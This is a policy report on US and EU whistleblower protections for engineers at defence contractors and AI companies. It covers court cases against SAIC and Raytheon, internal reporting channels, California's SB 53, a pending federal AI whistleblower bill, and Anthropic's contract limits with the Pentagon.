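According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4701*, the head of the agency can order the company to end the reprisal, reinstate the engineer with back pay and benefits, and pay her costs and lawyers' fees. The agency can also consider disciplining any of its own officials who took part. Either side can appeal against the order to a federal court of appeals within 60 days. If the engineer sues the company, she can seek compensatory damages as well as the other remedies. PolicyRisk notes that none of this covers intelligence work.

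### What each side has to prove

The contractor statute takes its burdens of proof from the law for civil servants. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan set them out in an August 2026 ruling, reproduced in Law.co's *Jefferson v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2026). The employee must show that she made a protected disclosure, that whoever decided to punish her knew about it, and that the disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the decision.

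A contributing factor is anything that, alone or together with other factors, tends to affect the outcome in any way. It needn't be the main reason. An employee can often use timing to show that her report was a contributing factor, for example if her manager learned of it in May and dismissed her in June.

The company can still win if it shows by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing without her report. To meet this standard, the company has to leave the jury with a firm belief that its account is true. The standard is higher than a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not, and lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

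Suppose a company dismisses an engineer three weeks after her report and blames missed deadlines. The jury thinks the report played some part but sees a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway. She should win under the contractor statute, because the company must prove that point by clear and convincing evidence, and 60% falls short of that standard.

With the same evidence, she would probably lose under the False Claims Act's own ban on retaliation. In *Johnson v. Raytheon* (Dennis, 2024), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held that an employee must prove "but-for" causation, meaning that the company wouldn't have dismissed her if she had kept quiet.

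A service member would probably lose too. Congress wrote the civil servants' burdens of proof into the contractor statute but not into the military one. Investigators decide military cases on a preponderance of the evidence, so a commander doesn't need clear and convincing evidence that he would have acted anyway. Service members generally can't sue over the reprisal either, perhaps because courts have long been reluctant to let troops challenge their superiors' decisions. That reluctance doesn't really explain the weaker standard, since an inspector general could apply the stronger one without involving a court.

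| | Contractor statute | False Claims Act | Service members' statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the case starts | Pentagon inspector general | Federal court | An inspector general |
| Time limit | Three years from the reprisal | Three years from the reprisal | One year from learning of it |
| Role the report must have played | Contributing factor | But-for cause, under the Raytheon ruling | Cause of the action, on a preponderance |
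| What the employer must show | Clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway | A legitimate reason, which the employee must then show is a pretext | Nothing comparable |
| Main remedies | Reinstatement, back pay, damages and legal costs | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, special damages and legal costs | Correction of military records, and possible discipline for the person responsible |

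### Hale and the rocket-launcher code

Deborah Hale's lawsuit resembles the hypothetical case of release 7.1 more closely than any other on the public record. She had worked in software safety since 1983. According to her complaint, as described in The Independent's *Military contractor says she was fired for noting problem*, the defence contractor SAIC hired her in September 2022 and promoted her to system safety manager on 1 April 2023. Her new job was to review the code of the Multiple Launch Rocket System line by line. Among other things, this code calculates a rocket's path from the targeting information operators type in.

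Hale alleges that she soon found several serious errors, which broke at least eight sets of rules from the Army, the Pentagon, NATO, NASA and others. She says she told her bosses and they did nothing. A week later she went to another manager, who brought in two more senior ones. Within days, she says, her supervisor told her she was coming off the project. She raised the errors again at a staff meeting on 13 April, where, by her account, a senior safety engineer supported her findings. The next day SAIC allegedly put her on unpaid leave and gave her until 12 May to find another post in the company. She didn't find one, and accuses SAIC of having since made it hard for her to get work elsewhere.

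Hale sued in state court, and the case has moved to federal court. She wants back pay, damages and her old job back. SAIC and the Army declined to comment on the litigation. No ruling on her allegations appears to be public as of early December 2026.

If Hale's dates are right, 13 days passed between her promotion and her unpaid leave, which would be strong evidence that her reports contributed to what happened. SAIC may have an explanation it hasn't made public. Outsiders also can't judge how dangerous the errors were, because the court filings don't specify them. One of the Army regulations Hale cites warns that software defects can cause an unplanned missile launch, but it refers to safety-critical software in general.

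Her complaint, as The Independent describes it, mentions reports only to people inside SAIC. The contractor statute would cover those reports only if at least one of those people was responsible for dealing with misconduct. State law may be broader. In Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contractors Are Silencing Their Cybersecurity Watchdogs* (2025), the whistleblower lawyer Matthew LaGarde says California, New York, Virginia and New Jersey have strong laws against retaliation, some stronger than the federal ones.

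### Jefferson's two claims

Marselles Jefferson has also sued SAIC, and much more is known about what happened inside the company in his case because a judge has reviewed the emails. Jefferson worked on cybersecurity at a US Air Force training centre in Germany, and SAIC gave him a lead role and a raise in February 2022. The next month, a new Air Force security manager told him that temporary systems should be left out of the vulnerability scans that went into an official database. Jefferson couldn't find that exception in the Pentagon's guidance, so he asked the centre's commander to confirm it in writing, but the commander never replied.

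On 8 April Jefferson emailed Air Force officials and SAIC managers about equipment and other problems and wrote that his job included reporting fraud, waste and abuse. SAIC's site manager forwarded the email to the company's employee-relations staff and said he intended to issue a written reprimand. An analyst there recommended a quiet talk and noted that SAIC hadn't disciplined other employees who went over their managers' heads. Jefferson's supervisor answered that the company was negotiating a new contract with the commander, and gave Jefferson a written warning the following week.

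In July SAIC put Jefferson on unpaid leave, citing an Air Force allegation about his timekeeping. The commander filed his formal timekeeping complaint three days after the leave began. SAIC dismissed Jefferson on 29 August for insubordination and refusing to comply with company investigations, among other reasons. An employee rarely sees emails like these before suing, which is a good reason not to give up just because an inspector general finds too little evidence.

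Jefferson sued under both the False Claims Act and the contractor statute. His False Claims Act claim survived an early challenge in May 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Former SAIC Cybersecurity Employee Advances Retaliation Claim* (2025) reported. SAIC argued that it couldn't have known he was blowing the whistle, because reporting security problems was part of his job. According to PubKGroup, a news service on government contracting, the court found his alleged reports went beyond his normal duties.

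Jefferson lost that claim in August 2026 at summary judgment, when a judge decides any issue on which no reasonable jury could find for the other side. His lawyers had relied on a part of the False Claims Act that applies when a company holds money or property and fails to deliver it to the government. Jefferson had complained about millions of dollars' worth of unused equipment, but SAIC neither bought nor owned it, and he couldn't connect the security scans to any money or property that SAIC owed. The ruling leaves open whether poor security scans could support a False Claims Act case under another theory, which his lawyers mentioned but didn't argue.

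The contractor statute requires only one of the kinds of wrongdoing it lists, not a false claim or missing property. Sooknanan held that a jury could find for Jefferson on every part of this claim and sent it to trial. She called SAIC's argument about causation "a stretch" because the warnings came soon after his emails, SAIC had promoted him only weeks before, and its reasons for dismissing him kept changing. An expert for SAIC considers his concerns unreasonable, and the jury may agree. No verdict appears to be public as of early December 2026, more than four years after his dismissal.

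The Air Force's part in the dispute could matter at trial. SAIC's managers say Air Force officials told them Jefferson could no longer enter the centre. Under DFARS's *203.903 Policy*, a reprisal by a contractor is illegal even if a government official asks for it, unless the official gives a mandatory order within the official's authority.

Other engineers have failed to connect their reports to a false claim. Linda Arce, a former Honeywell engineer, said the company had fired her for calling attention to fraud under a Navy contract. Bloomberg Law's *Honeywell Stops Engineer's Bid to Revive Retaliation Lawsuit* (2025) reports that an appeals court rejected her claim because she hadn't shown that she had engaged in activity the False Claims Act protects. An engineer considering both laws should look for the invoice or certificate that a false statement supported. If she can't find one, the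 contractor statute probably gives her a better chance.

### The Raytheon engineer who wouldn't sign off

Dana Johnson worked for Raytheon for 30 years, most recently as a systems engineer on a secret Navy sensor programme. By his account, a fault in the code would have disabled a radar mode in Navy aircraft. He corrected the code, but Raytheon didn't recalibrate the radars to match, because that would have been slow and expensive. A manager told him to sign off on the project anyway. Johnson refused because signing would have meant making a false statement to the Navy, and he says Raytheon then told the Navy there was no problem.

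A district court ruled early in the case that this refusal, as Johnson described it, was protected activity under the False Claims Act. According to PubKGroup, it was protected because he had told his supervisor why he wouldn't certify the work. An engineer in the same position should put the reason in writing, because a manager could otherwise describe the refusal as a missed deadline.

Johnson complained to supervisors and managers for a couple of years but never used Raytheon's or the Navy's official channels. He alleges that Raytheon responded by watching him more closely and inventing misconduct. In January 2015 a Raytheon security officer reported him to the Navy for suspected security violations. Raytheon says its contract required the report. The Navy found that he had used unauthorised software to scan a protected network more than 100 times and had used, without permission, a computer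 reserved for Boeing work. The Pentagon revoked his top-secret clearance that September, and Raytheon dismissed him in October.

The appeals court ruled in February 2024 that it had no power to consider Johnson's claims that Raytheon had monitored, reported and dismissed him in retaliation, because they would have required it to question the decision on his clearance. The court did consider his claim that a Raytheon security employee had twice told him to stop talking to the Navy about problems, but rejected it because the employee wasn't his supervisor and hadn't threatened him.

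### When the government revokes a clearance

Because of the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, courts rarely review the reasons for revoking a clearance. The Court held that the board that hears civil servants' appeals couldn't review the substance of a clearance decision. The justices thought that the Constitution gives these decisions to the president and that outsiders were poorly placed to predict whether someone might compromise secrets. A court or board can still check whether the government actually denied a clearance, whether the job required one and whether officials followed the proper procedure.

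Johnson argued that he was challenging only Raytheon's actions. The judges replied that they couldn't decide whether Raytheon's accusations were false without also deciding whether the Pentagon had been wrong to believe them. The same reasoning would probably limit a claim under the contractor statute.

Judge Stephen Higginson dissented. He didn't think *Egan* should stop courts from reviewing a private company's decision to dismiss a whistleblower, and he cited an earlier warning that Raytheon's approach could effectively make contractors immune when an employee loses a clearance. He also quoted an estimate that more than four million people were eligible for a clearance in 2019.

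The majority faced a difficulty because Raytheon's reason for dismissing Johnson was the same as the Pentagon's reason for revoking his clearance. But Higginson's worry seems justified. The engineers best placed to find a fault in classified software all need clearances, and their employers must report them for suspected security violations. If a company makes such a report in bad faith and the government believes it, the employee may never get a court to examine the company's motive.

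Courts have let some claims involving security clearances proceed. In 2012, the federal appeals court in Washington allowed an FBI employee to pursue a claim that colleagues had knowingly made false security reports about him, which an investigation had found baseless. In 2011, the appeals court for the western states heard a claim from an engineer of Iranian descent whom Raytheon had dismissed after the government denied him a clearance. It did so because he had evidence that the company kept other engineers who lacked one. Johnson had no comparable evidence, and none that Raytheon could have moved him to unclassified work. It can therefore help an engineer who loses her clearance to record which unclassified jobs were open at the time and whether the company gave such jobs to others in her position.

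An engineer whose security clearance is revoked can challenge the revocation outside court. Under Presidential Policy Directive 19, she can ask the agency's inspector general to examine whether it was a reprisal, and then ask for a review by a panel of three inspectors general. The panel can recommend that the agency change its decision but can't order it to. The 2014 law on retaliation through clearances generally allows only 90 days to appeal.

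An engineer should be especially careful to follow security rules after making a report. Her employer could dismiss her for a violation it previously tolerated, such as using an unauthorised diagnostic tool, and no court would examine that reason.

Companies have had less success using secrecy as a general defence. Raytheon asked the district court to dismiss Johnson's case because its Navy work was confidential. The court refused because it found no authority for a company to make that argument on the government's behalf. The government itself can ask a court to keep state secrets out of a case, which sometimes ends the case. Secrecy also slowed Johnson down, because many of the documents he wanted were on classified systems and the Navy had to review them first.

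### What the inspector general's numbers show

From April to September 2025, the Pentagon inspector general's office closed nine investigations of alleged reprisal and substantiated one, the Honeywell case. DoD OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) also lists four investigations into whether superiors had restricted service members from contacting Congress or an inspector general. The office substantiated two of those. The semiannual report's section on whistleblowers doesn't give the number of reprisal complaints the office received.

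The latest figures run to March 2026 but are less detailed. The summary of DoW OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) gives a combined total of 15 completed investigations of reprisal, restriction and misconduct by senior officials, compared with 16 in the previous six months. The total doesn't show how many complainants won.

An engineer can infer very little about her own chances from one substantiated case in nine (11%). Even if the nine were a random sample, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 48%. At least three of the nine complainants were service members, who face the weaker standard of proof. The rate also excludes people whose complaints were never fully investigated. If the office had turned away 81 of 90 complainants and investigated the other nine, only one in 90 would have won.

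DoD OIG's own cases are also a small part of the total. In a half-year report from late 2024, it counted three reprisal and restriction investigations that it had released and 138 other investigations that the services and defence agencies carried out under its oversight.

Some complaints surely are weak, but the rate could be low even if most were true, because managers seldom write down an unlawful motive and an employee with good evidence may settle or go to court after 210 days. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* reports that federal watchdogs are doing less oversight as their staffs shrink, so a drop in closed cases could mean only that there are fewer investigators.

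LaGarde, the lawyer who wrote for Bloomberg Government, says retaliation claims by cybersecurity staff rose dramatically in the year to November 2025. He attributes this to new Pentagon rules under which outsiders would begin to check some contractors' claims about their own security. That is plausible, but his evidence comes from the people who approach his firm. The inspector general's counts can't confirm or rule out the rise, because they don't separate cybersecurity or software cases from the rest.

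A substantiated complaint doesn't guarantee a quick remedy either. The contractor statute gives an agency head 30 days to decide on relief, but the Air Force was still reviewing its response in August 2025 to the findings against Honeywell that the inspector general had published in April. In a case against another contractor, L.C. Industries, the Army was waiting for litigation to finish before responding. After investigators substantiated a restriction complaint in the Georgia Army National Guard, the Army closed the matter without acting against the person responsible.

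## Setting up a reporting channel inside a company

Many of the engineers in these lawsuits complained internally first, as Dana Johnson did at Raytheon and Marselles Jefferson did at SAIC. A reporting channel sends such concerns to people who don't run the project. The employer has to build one that works, and outsiders such as contracting officers, investors and job applicants have to judge whether it does.

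### Who receives the report

An ordinary company hotline is often answered by an outside firm or a compliance office whose staff hold no security clearance, so an engineer on a classified project can't tell them much. The company needs at least two cleared recipients, in case one is on leave or is the subject of the complaint. Each recipient must also have a need to know for every programme they cover, and a secure room or network where staff can reach them. Engineers can still use the ordinary hotline to ask only for a meeting.

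A company can't always get a compliance lawyer access to the government's most restricted programmes on its own, because the government decides who gets in. During contract negotiations, the company should ask the agency to put the lawyer on the access list. If the agency refuses, the company should tell staff so when they join the programme, and show them how to reach the inspector general over a classified network.

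The channel needs someone other than the company's security officer to receive reports. He already has a clearance, but he must report suspected security violations to the government. At Raytheon, such a report led to Johnson losing his clearance and then his job. An engineer who found a fault by opening a file she wasn't supposed to see would have good reason to avoid the security officer.

The contractor statute protects internal reports only if the recipient's duties include dealing with misconduct. An employer can establish this in advance by writing that duty into the recipients' job descriptions and giving staff their names.

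### Independence and anonymity

The person who receives reports shouldn't work under the programme's manager or earn a bonus from the programme's revenue. A board committee should decide the recipient's pay and any dismissal. The recipient also needs some control over what happens to the engineer who files a report. At SAIC, Jefferson's supervisor was free to ignore the employee-relations analyst's milder advice. A company could require someone outside the programme to approve any dismissal, demotion or transfer of the engineer in the year after a report. A poor performer might file a report to gain this protection, but the outside approver can still allow discipline if the evidence for it predates the report.

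Anonymity works better in a company of 5,000 than in a cleared team of six. If only two people can read the approval logs, a report about two-second approvals must have come from one of them. Investigators can hide the source by requesting logs from several teams at once. Classified networks usually record who opens and sends what, so on those networks the company should promise confidentiality instead of anonymity. The recipient then knows the engineer's name but keeps it from her managers.

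Some employees may still be afraid to use a reporting channel. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an AI company employee who expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". The paper comes from groups that campaign for such protections, and a few anonymous quotations don't show how common the fear is. Another employee in the same survey didn't know that any government channel existed. A company can fix that with one page of instructions on how to reach those channels.

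Recipients should also compare reports. Wilson and colleagues describe whistleblowers at the aircraft maker Boeing who had each seen safety hazards but didn't know of one another, which made it easier for the company to dismiss them individually. Two engineers on separate classified programmes may not be allowed to discuss their work. If both report that shared code skips a check, only a recipient with access to both programmes can connect the reports.

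### Deadlines and the power to stop a release

The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires companies to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. California's law on advanced AI requires monthly updates. These are useful minimums, but a team that ships software every two weeks could ship six more versions in three months. Someone outside the team should therefore do a first check before the next release to see whether the report describes a missing safeguard that the contract requires. For release 7.1, the hypothetical targeting software that lost its confirmation step, this check would take about an hour.

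If the report looks right, the recipient needs the power to hold the release. One workable rule would allow a hold of five working days, which only the chief executive could lift early, in writing. If 12 reports a year each lead to a full hold and two turn out to be right, the company delays releases by a total of 60 working days to stop two faults. That may be justified for a targeting tool, but a held update might also fix a fault in a ship's missile defence. The hold should cover only the disputed change where the team can separate it, and the customer should decide what to do in an emergency. For software already in the field, the company can usually only warn the contracting officer quickly.

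The company should also let engineers refuse. Wilson and colleagues note that American aviation workers can refuse tasks that they reasonably believe would violate aviation rules or law. The contractor statute doesn't mention refusal, but an employer can promise the same right in its own policy.

### Escalation and records

Some reports have to bypass management. A named director should hear immediately if the chief executive lifts a hold or if a report accuses an executive, since a quarterly summary would arrive too late. The policy should also tell staff that they can report to an inspector general or Congress at any time, without going to the company first.

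Congress may soon require some suppliers to report certain risks. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that covers large AI suppliers with at least $100 million in Pentagon contracts. Suppliers would have 72 hours to report anything that presents an acute national security risk, and the secretary of defense would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees. The bill mainly concerns espionage, theft and sabotage, but its phrase "any information, incident or development" could arguably cover a dangerous fault in a model. The bill also asks suppliers about their measures against insider threats. A careless company could treat an engineer who collects evidence as an insider threat, so the people who run the reporting channel and the insider-threat programme should agree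 beforehand on how to tell the difference.

Outsiders should ask for figures on what happened after people raised concerns, because a policy that promises to take every concern seriously will tell them little. The table compares two hypothetical companies of the same size, each with staff turnover of about 10% a year.

| Last year's record | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received, each from a different person | 40 | 40 |
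| Reports answered within seven days | 40 | 40 |
| Reports that investigators upheld | 2 | 12 |
| Reports that led to a change in a product or a test | 0 | 9 |
| Reporters who left within a year | 14 | 5 |

Both companies can truthfully claim that they answer every report within a week. But 14 of the 40 employees who filed reports at Company A have left, more than three times the four or so expected with 10% turnover. This doesn't prove reprisal, because unhappy people are more likely both to complain and to leave. Company B may also simply have more faults. Still, an outsider who sees Company A's record should ask to interview some of the 14 who left. For classified programmes, a cleared auditor could check the cases and publish only the totals.

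### What federal contracts already require

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for American government contracts, requires many companies to set up a reporting channel. Its ethics clause applies to contracts worth more than several million dollars that last at least 120 days. The contractor must have a written code of conduct and an internal way to report misconduct anonymously or confidentially, such as a hotline. It must also tell the agency's inspector general in writing if it finds credible evidence of certain federal crimes, such as fraud or bribery, or of a False Claims Act violation. A company that billed the Army for release 7.1 as though it met the specification could well have this duty. A separate Pentagon clause requires contractors to tell employees in writing about their whistleblower rights.

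The ethics clause exempts small businesses and sellers of commercial products and services from the reporting mechanism, but they must still disclose fraud. A company that sells the Pentagon the same model it sells everyone else may therefore not need a hotline under this clause. The regulation doesn't generally govern "other transactions", flexible agreements that the Pentagon often uses for prototypes, including its 2025 award to OpenAI of up to $200 million. An outsider can't assume that any of these clauses applies without knowing what kind of agreement a supplier has.

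Another rule bars agencies from contracting with companies whose confidentiality agreements stop staff from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to federal investigators. The matching clause, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition on Requiring Certain Internal Confidentiality Agreements or Statements* (2020), covers any written statement about nondisclosure of company information that a contractor's employees or subcontractors must sign. The contractor must also tell current staff that any restriction on such reporting in an older agreement no longer applies. A term requiring an engineer to get the general counsel's permission before reporting fraud to an inspector general would almost certainly break the rule.

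The ban protects only lawful reports of waste, fraud and abuse to federal investigators and law enforcement. It doesn't protect conversations with journalists, and it wouldn't help much with an agreement that forbade criticism of a lawful product. It also doesn't apply to the government's own secrecy agreements. *Prohibition*, a commercial summary of the rule, gives the examples of Standard Form 312 and Form 4414, which people sign to get access to classified information.

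OpenAI's old exit agreements show why the wording matters. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A non-disparagement promise isn't obviously a "nondisclosure" agreement, so the contract clause might not have covered it. In July 2024, OpenAI employees also alleged in a complaint to the securities regulator that the company required staff to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. If that was true, the same term in a defence contractor's agreements would be much harder to justify.

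### What AI companies have published

The policies and laws in this area are easier to compare when applied to one case. Suppose an engineer at an AI company learns that an Army unit uses her company's model to rank targets. The use is lawful, but her own unclassified tests suggest that the model sometimes mistakes clinics for barracks.

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024, offers staff an anonymous hotline and says they can report possible legal violations to government agencies. The company's 2025 framework for managing severe risks directs staff to this policy if they think OpenAI has broken the framework. Wilson and colleagues noted in June 2025 that OpenAI's assurance about law enforcement didn't appear to cover disclosures to Congress and didn't clearly rule out reprisals. The engineer could use the hotline, but she would do best to identify a company rule on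 military use that the deployment breaks.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff report breaches anonymously to the officer in charge of the policy. Reports about that officer could go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. However, the policy dealt with catastrophic risks, so it probably didn't cover a model that mislabels clinics. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so staff should check the current text.

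Microsoft and Palantir have gone further by letting employees report concerns about lawful work. In November 2025, after a dispute over the Israeli military's use of its cloud services, Microsoft told employees that they could use its internal reporting portal to raise concerns anonymously about how it develops and deploys technology. Forbes reported in 2013 that Palantir engineers could use a hotline called the Batphone to tell directors anonymously about customer work that they considered unethical, and that one call had led the company to drop a job. The Batphone may no longer operate, but the report shows that a defence supplier can accept ethical objections to lawful work and stay in business. The engineer with the clinic tests could use either channel as described.

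Google's code of conduct forbids retaliation against staff who report possible violations, though some employees at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, have described a fear of speaking out about military work. None of these published policies appears to explain how an engineer should report classified details. The companies may have separate instructions for cleared staff. If so, they could publish an unclassified summary that states what type of recipient handles these reports and confirms that someone outside the programme has access, without revealing anything useful to an adversary.

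### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company like Palantir that builds software around other firms' models isn't covered unless it trains one of that size itself.

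The special whistleblower protection in California's AI law covers only an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A safety tester at a frontier developer probably qualifies. An engineer who adapts the model for a military customer may not, and an outside contractor doesn't. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The word "illusion" goes a little too far, because California's older labour law still applies to everyone else. According to *Whistleblower Protections*, a guide from the AI advocacy group Encode, that law protects employees who report to a government agency what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. It offers little to someone worried about a lawful use.

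Covered employees can report two things to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate. One is a violation of SB 53's safety and transparency rules. The other is a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". That means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways:

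- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition expressly excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". A California State Assembly committee analysis lists this among the exemptions that lawmakers added by amendment. The exemption excludes most of the concerns an engineer is likely to have about lawful military AI, however many people might die. Even without it, few targeting errors would meet the definition. The strike on the school in Minab killed far more than 50 people, but commanders approved it, and the company would argue that their approval was human oversight. A court would then have to decide whether a hurried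 approval is "meaningful" oversight.

SB 53 would therefore almost certainly not protect the engineer with the clinic tests for reporting the danger. If her company's published safety framework covered the problem and the company had broken it, she could report that violation instead. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so a secrecy term in a classified contract might override her right to approach the state attorney general.

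SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to provide a fairly good reporting channel for the risks it does cover. The company must let covered employees report anonymously if they believe in good faith that there is a danger or violation, and must update them every month on the investigation and its response. It must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those accused in a report. From 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the employee reports his office has reviewed.

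SB 53 is also stronger than the federal contractor statute because it lets a court order temporary relief while a case continues, if there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer has retaliated. The court must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. Such a rule might have helped Jefferson, who was still waiting for a trial four years after his dismissal.

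Congress might replace the law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that under the proposed FRONTIER Act, the federal government would take over regulation of frontier safety from California, New York and Illinois. Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the bill, hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. The bill does not appear to have become law as of early December 2026.

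### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors in the AI industry. They could report to a regulator, law enforcement, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague who can investigate or act. The bill covers security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, AI-related violations of federal law, and a company's "failure to appropriately respond" when AI poses a serious and specific danger to national security, public health or public safety.

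The last category doesn't require anyone to have broken a law. Smulison argues in *The Future of AI Regulation* that this matters because serious risks can appear before lawmakers have prohibited anything. The article was written for the National Whistleblower Center, which supports the bill. The engineer with the clinic tests would have a much better case under this bill than under SB 53, because she could point to a specific fault and to her managers' refusal to fix it. A company might reply that "public safety" doesn't include foreigners in a war zone, though she could add that a faulty targeting tool also endangers national security. If her only objection was that machines shouldn't rank human targets, the bill probably wouldn't protect her.

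The words "failure to appropriately respond" could cause trouble even in a strong case. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete them. They argue that an engineer would have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to a cosmetic fix. The phrase also causes a problem when an engineer first reports a danger to her supervisor. The company hasn't yet had a chance to respond, so there may be no "failure" to report. A company's lawyers might argue that Congress meant to leave this first warning unprotected, though that is very unlikely.

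Unlike the contractor statute, the bill doesn't exclude intelligence work. It could restore the access to a jury that intelligence contractors' staff lost when Congress passed the defence act for fiscal 2013. But it protects only a "lawful act", so an engineer still couldn't give classified details to a congressional aide who lacks a clearance.

An employee who suffered a reprisal would complain to the Labor Department, and could sue if the department made no final decision within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages and legal costs. No employment contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first. The 180-day limit addresses a weakness in the aviation law on which the bill draws. Wilson and colleagues report that the Labor Department took nearly four years to investigate one Boeing whistleblower's complaint.

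The bill's deadline for complaining to the Labor Department is less clear than most summaries suggest. The bill borrows its complaint procedure from the aviation law, which gives aviation workers only 90 days to file. The six-year limit that supporters cite applies to lawsuits, which have to follow a complaint. Congress should state the complaint deadline in the bill. If the bill passes as written, an engineer should assume that she has 90 days.

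Gitau and colleagues also point out that the bill may not protect staff of independent AI testing organisations from retaliation by a model's developer, rather than by their own employer. That gap would matter in defence, where an outside tester may be the first to notice that a vendor left bad results out of a report.

The bill has support from both parties. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups urged the committee with jurisdiction to take it up. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on 5 November and reported that Grassley had tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September. Any one senator can block a bill under that procedure. If Congress doesn't pass it before 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce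 it again.

### The EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. They can report inside their company or to the authorities. The European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool in November 2025 that accepts anonymous reports about general-purpose models in any official EU language.

The AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a government or a company. It therefore doesn't cover a tool built only to rank targets. The engineer with the clinic tests couldn't report the Army's use as a breach, and if she works in California, the directive would probably do little to stop an American employer from dismissing her.

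Despite the exclusion, a company that sells a general-purpose model to European civilians must meet the Act's rules for such models, even if an army also uses it. If the company hid a serious safety incident from the AI Office, an employee in Paris could report that breach even if she discovered it during military work, as long as the report contained no classified information.

### Leaks, trade secrets and weak complaints

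Companies worry that wider protection would give employees an excuse to reveal trade secrets. Wilson and colleagues answer that a whistleblower can often report the result of a safety test without explaining how the model works. When the details are necessary, American trade-secret law already lets people give them in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. They add that few whistleblowers are known to have revealed trade secrets, but this evidence is weaker than it sounds because a company might prefer not to publicise such a loss. The first two points are convincing for reports to government, and none of the American laws or bills above protects an employee who gives secrets to a competitor.

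Leaks of dangerous technical details are a more serious worry in defence. A report that explains how to make a targeting model ignore a tank could help an enemy even if it is unclassified. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would let an engineer send such a report to any member of Congress, and some members' offices may not be equipped to keep it safe. She can reduce the risk by telling the member what kind of fault exists and giving an inspector general the test that reveals it. Employers can help by providing a secure way to do this, which also makes a frustrated engineer less likely to use her private email.

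Supporters of wider protection partly disagree about public disclosure. Wilson and colleagues would keep trade secrets within the company and government. Gitau and colleagues would also protect public disclosures when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when a serious danger is imminent. The two positions are compatible if the public statement leaves out trade secrets. Public disclosures about classified military work would need much tighter limits.

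The bill has limits that address another objection, that broad protection invites weak complaints and makes it harder to dismiss poor performers. It requires a reasonable belief, and under the burden of proof it borrows, an employer can still win with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Some people would still abuse the protection, but it would mainly cause problems for companies that keep poor records of why they discipline people. An employer with a good channel would already have the engineer's report, the test that confirmed or disproved it, and a dated explanation of any later dismissal, written by someone outside the engineer's programme.

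## Refusing the work: contract limits, open letters and resignations

When an engineer objects to a lawful military use of AI, a reporting channel can rarely help her, because investigators have no violation to find. She can press her employer to refuse the use, or leave. Employers that refuse usually do so through a contract that bars the customer from using the software for certain purposes. Anthropic tried to keep two such limits in 2026, and the lawsuits that followed have made public an unusual amount about how the Pentagon responds to such limits.

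### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic and the Pentagon got on well until late 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and that in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than the commercial ones and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

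In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered similar language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

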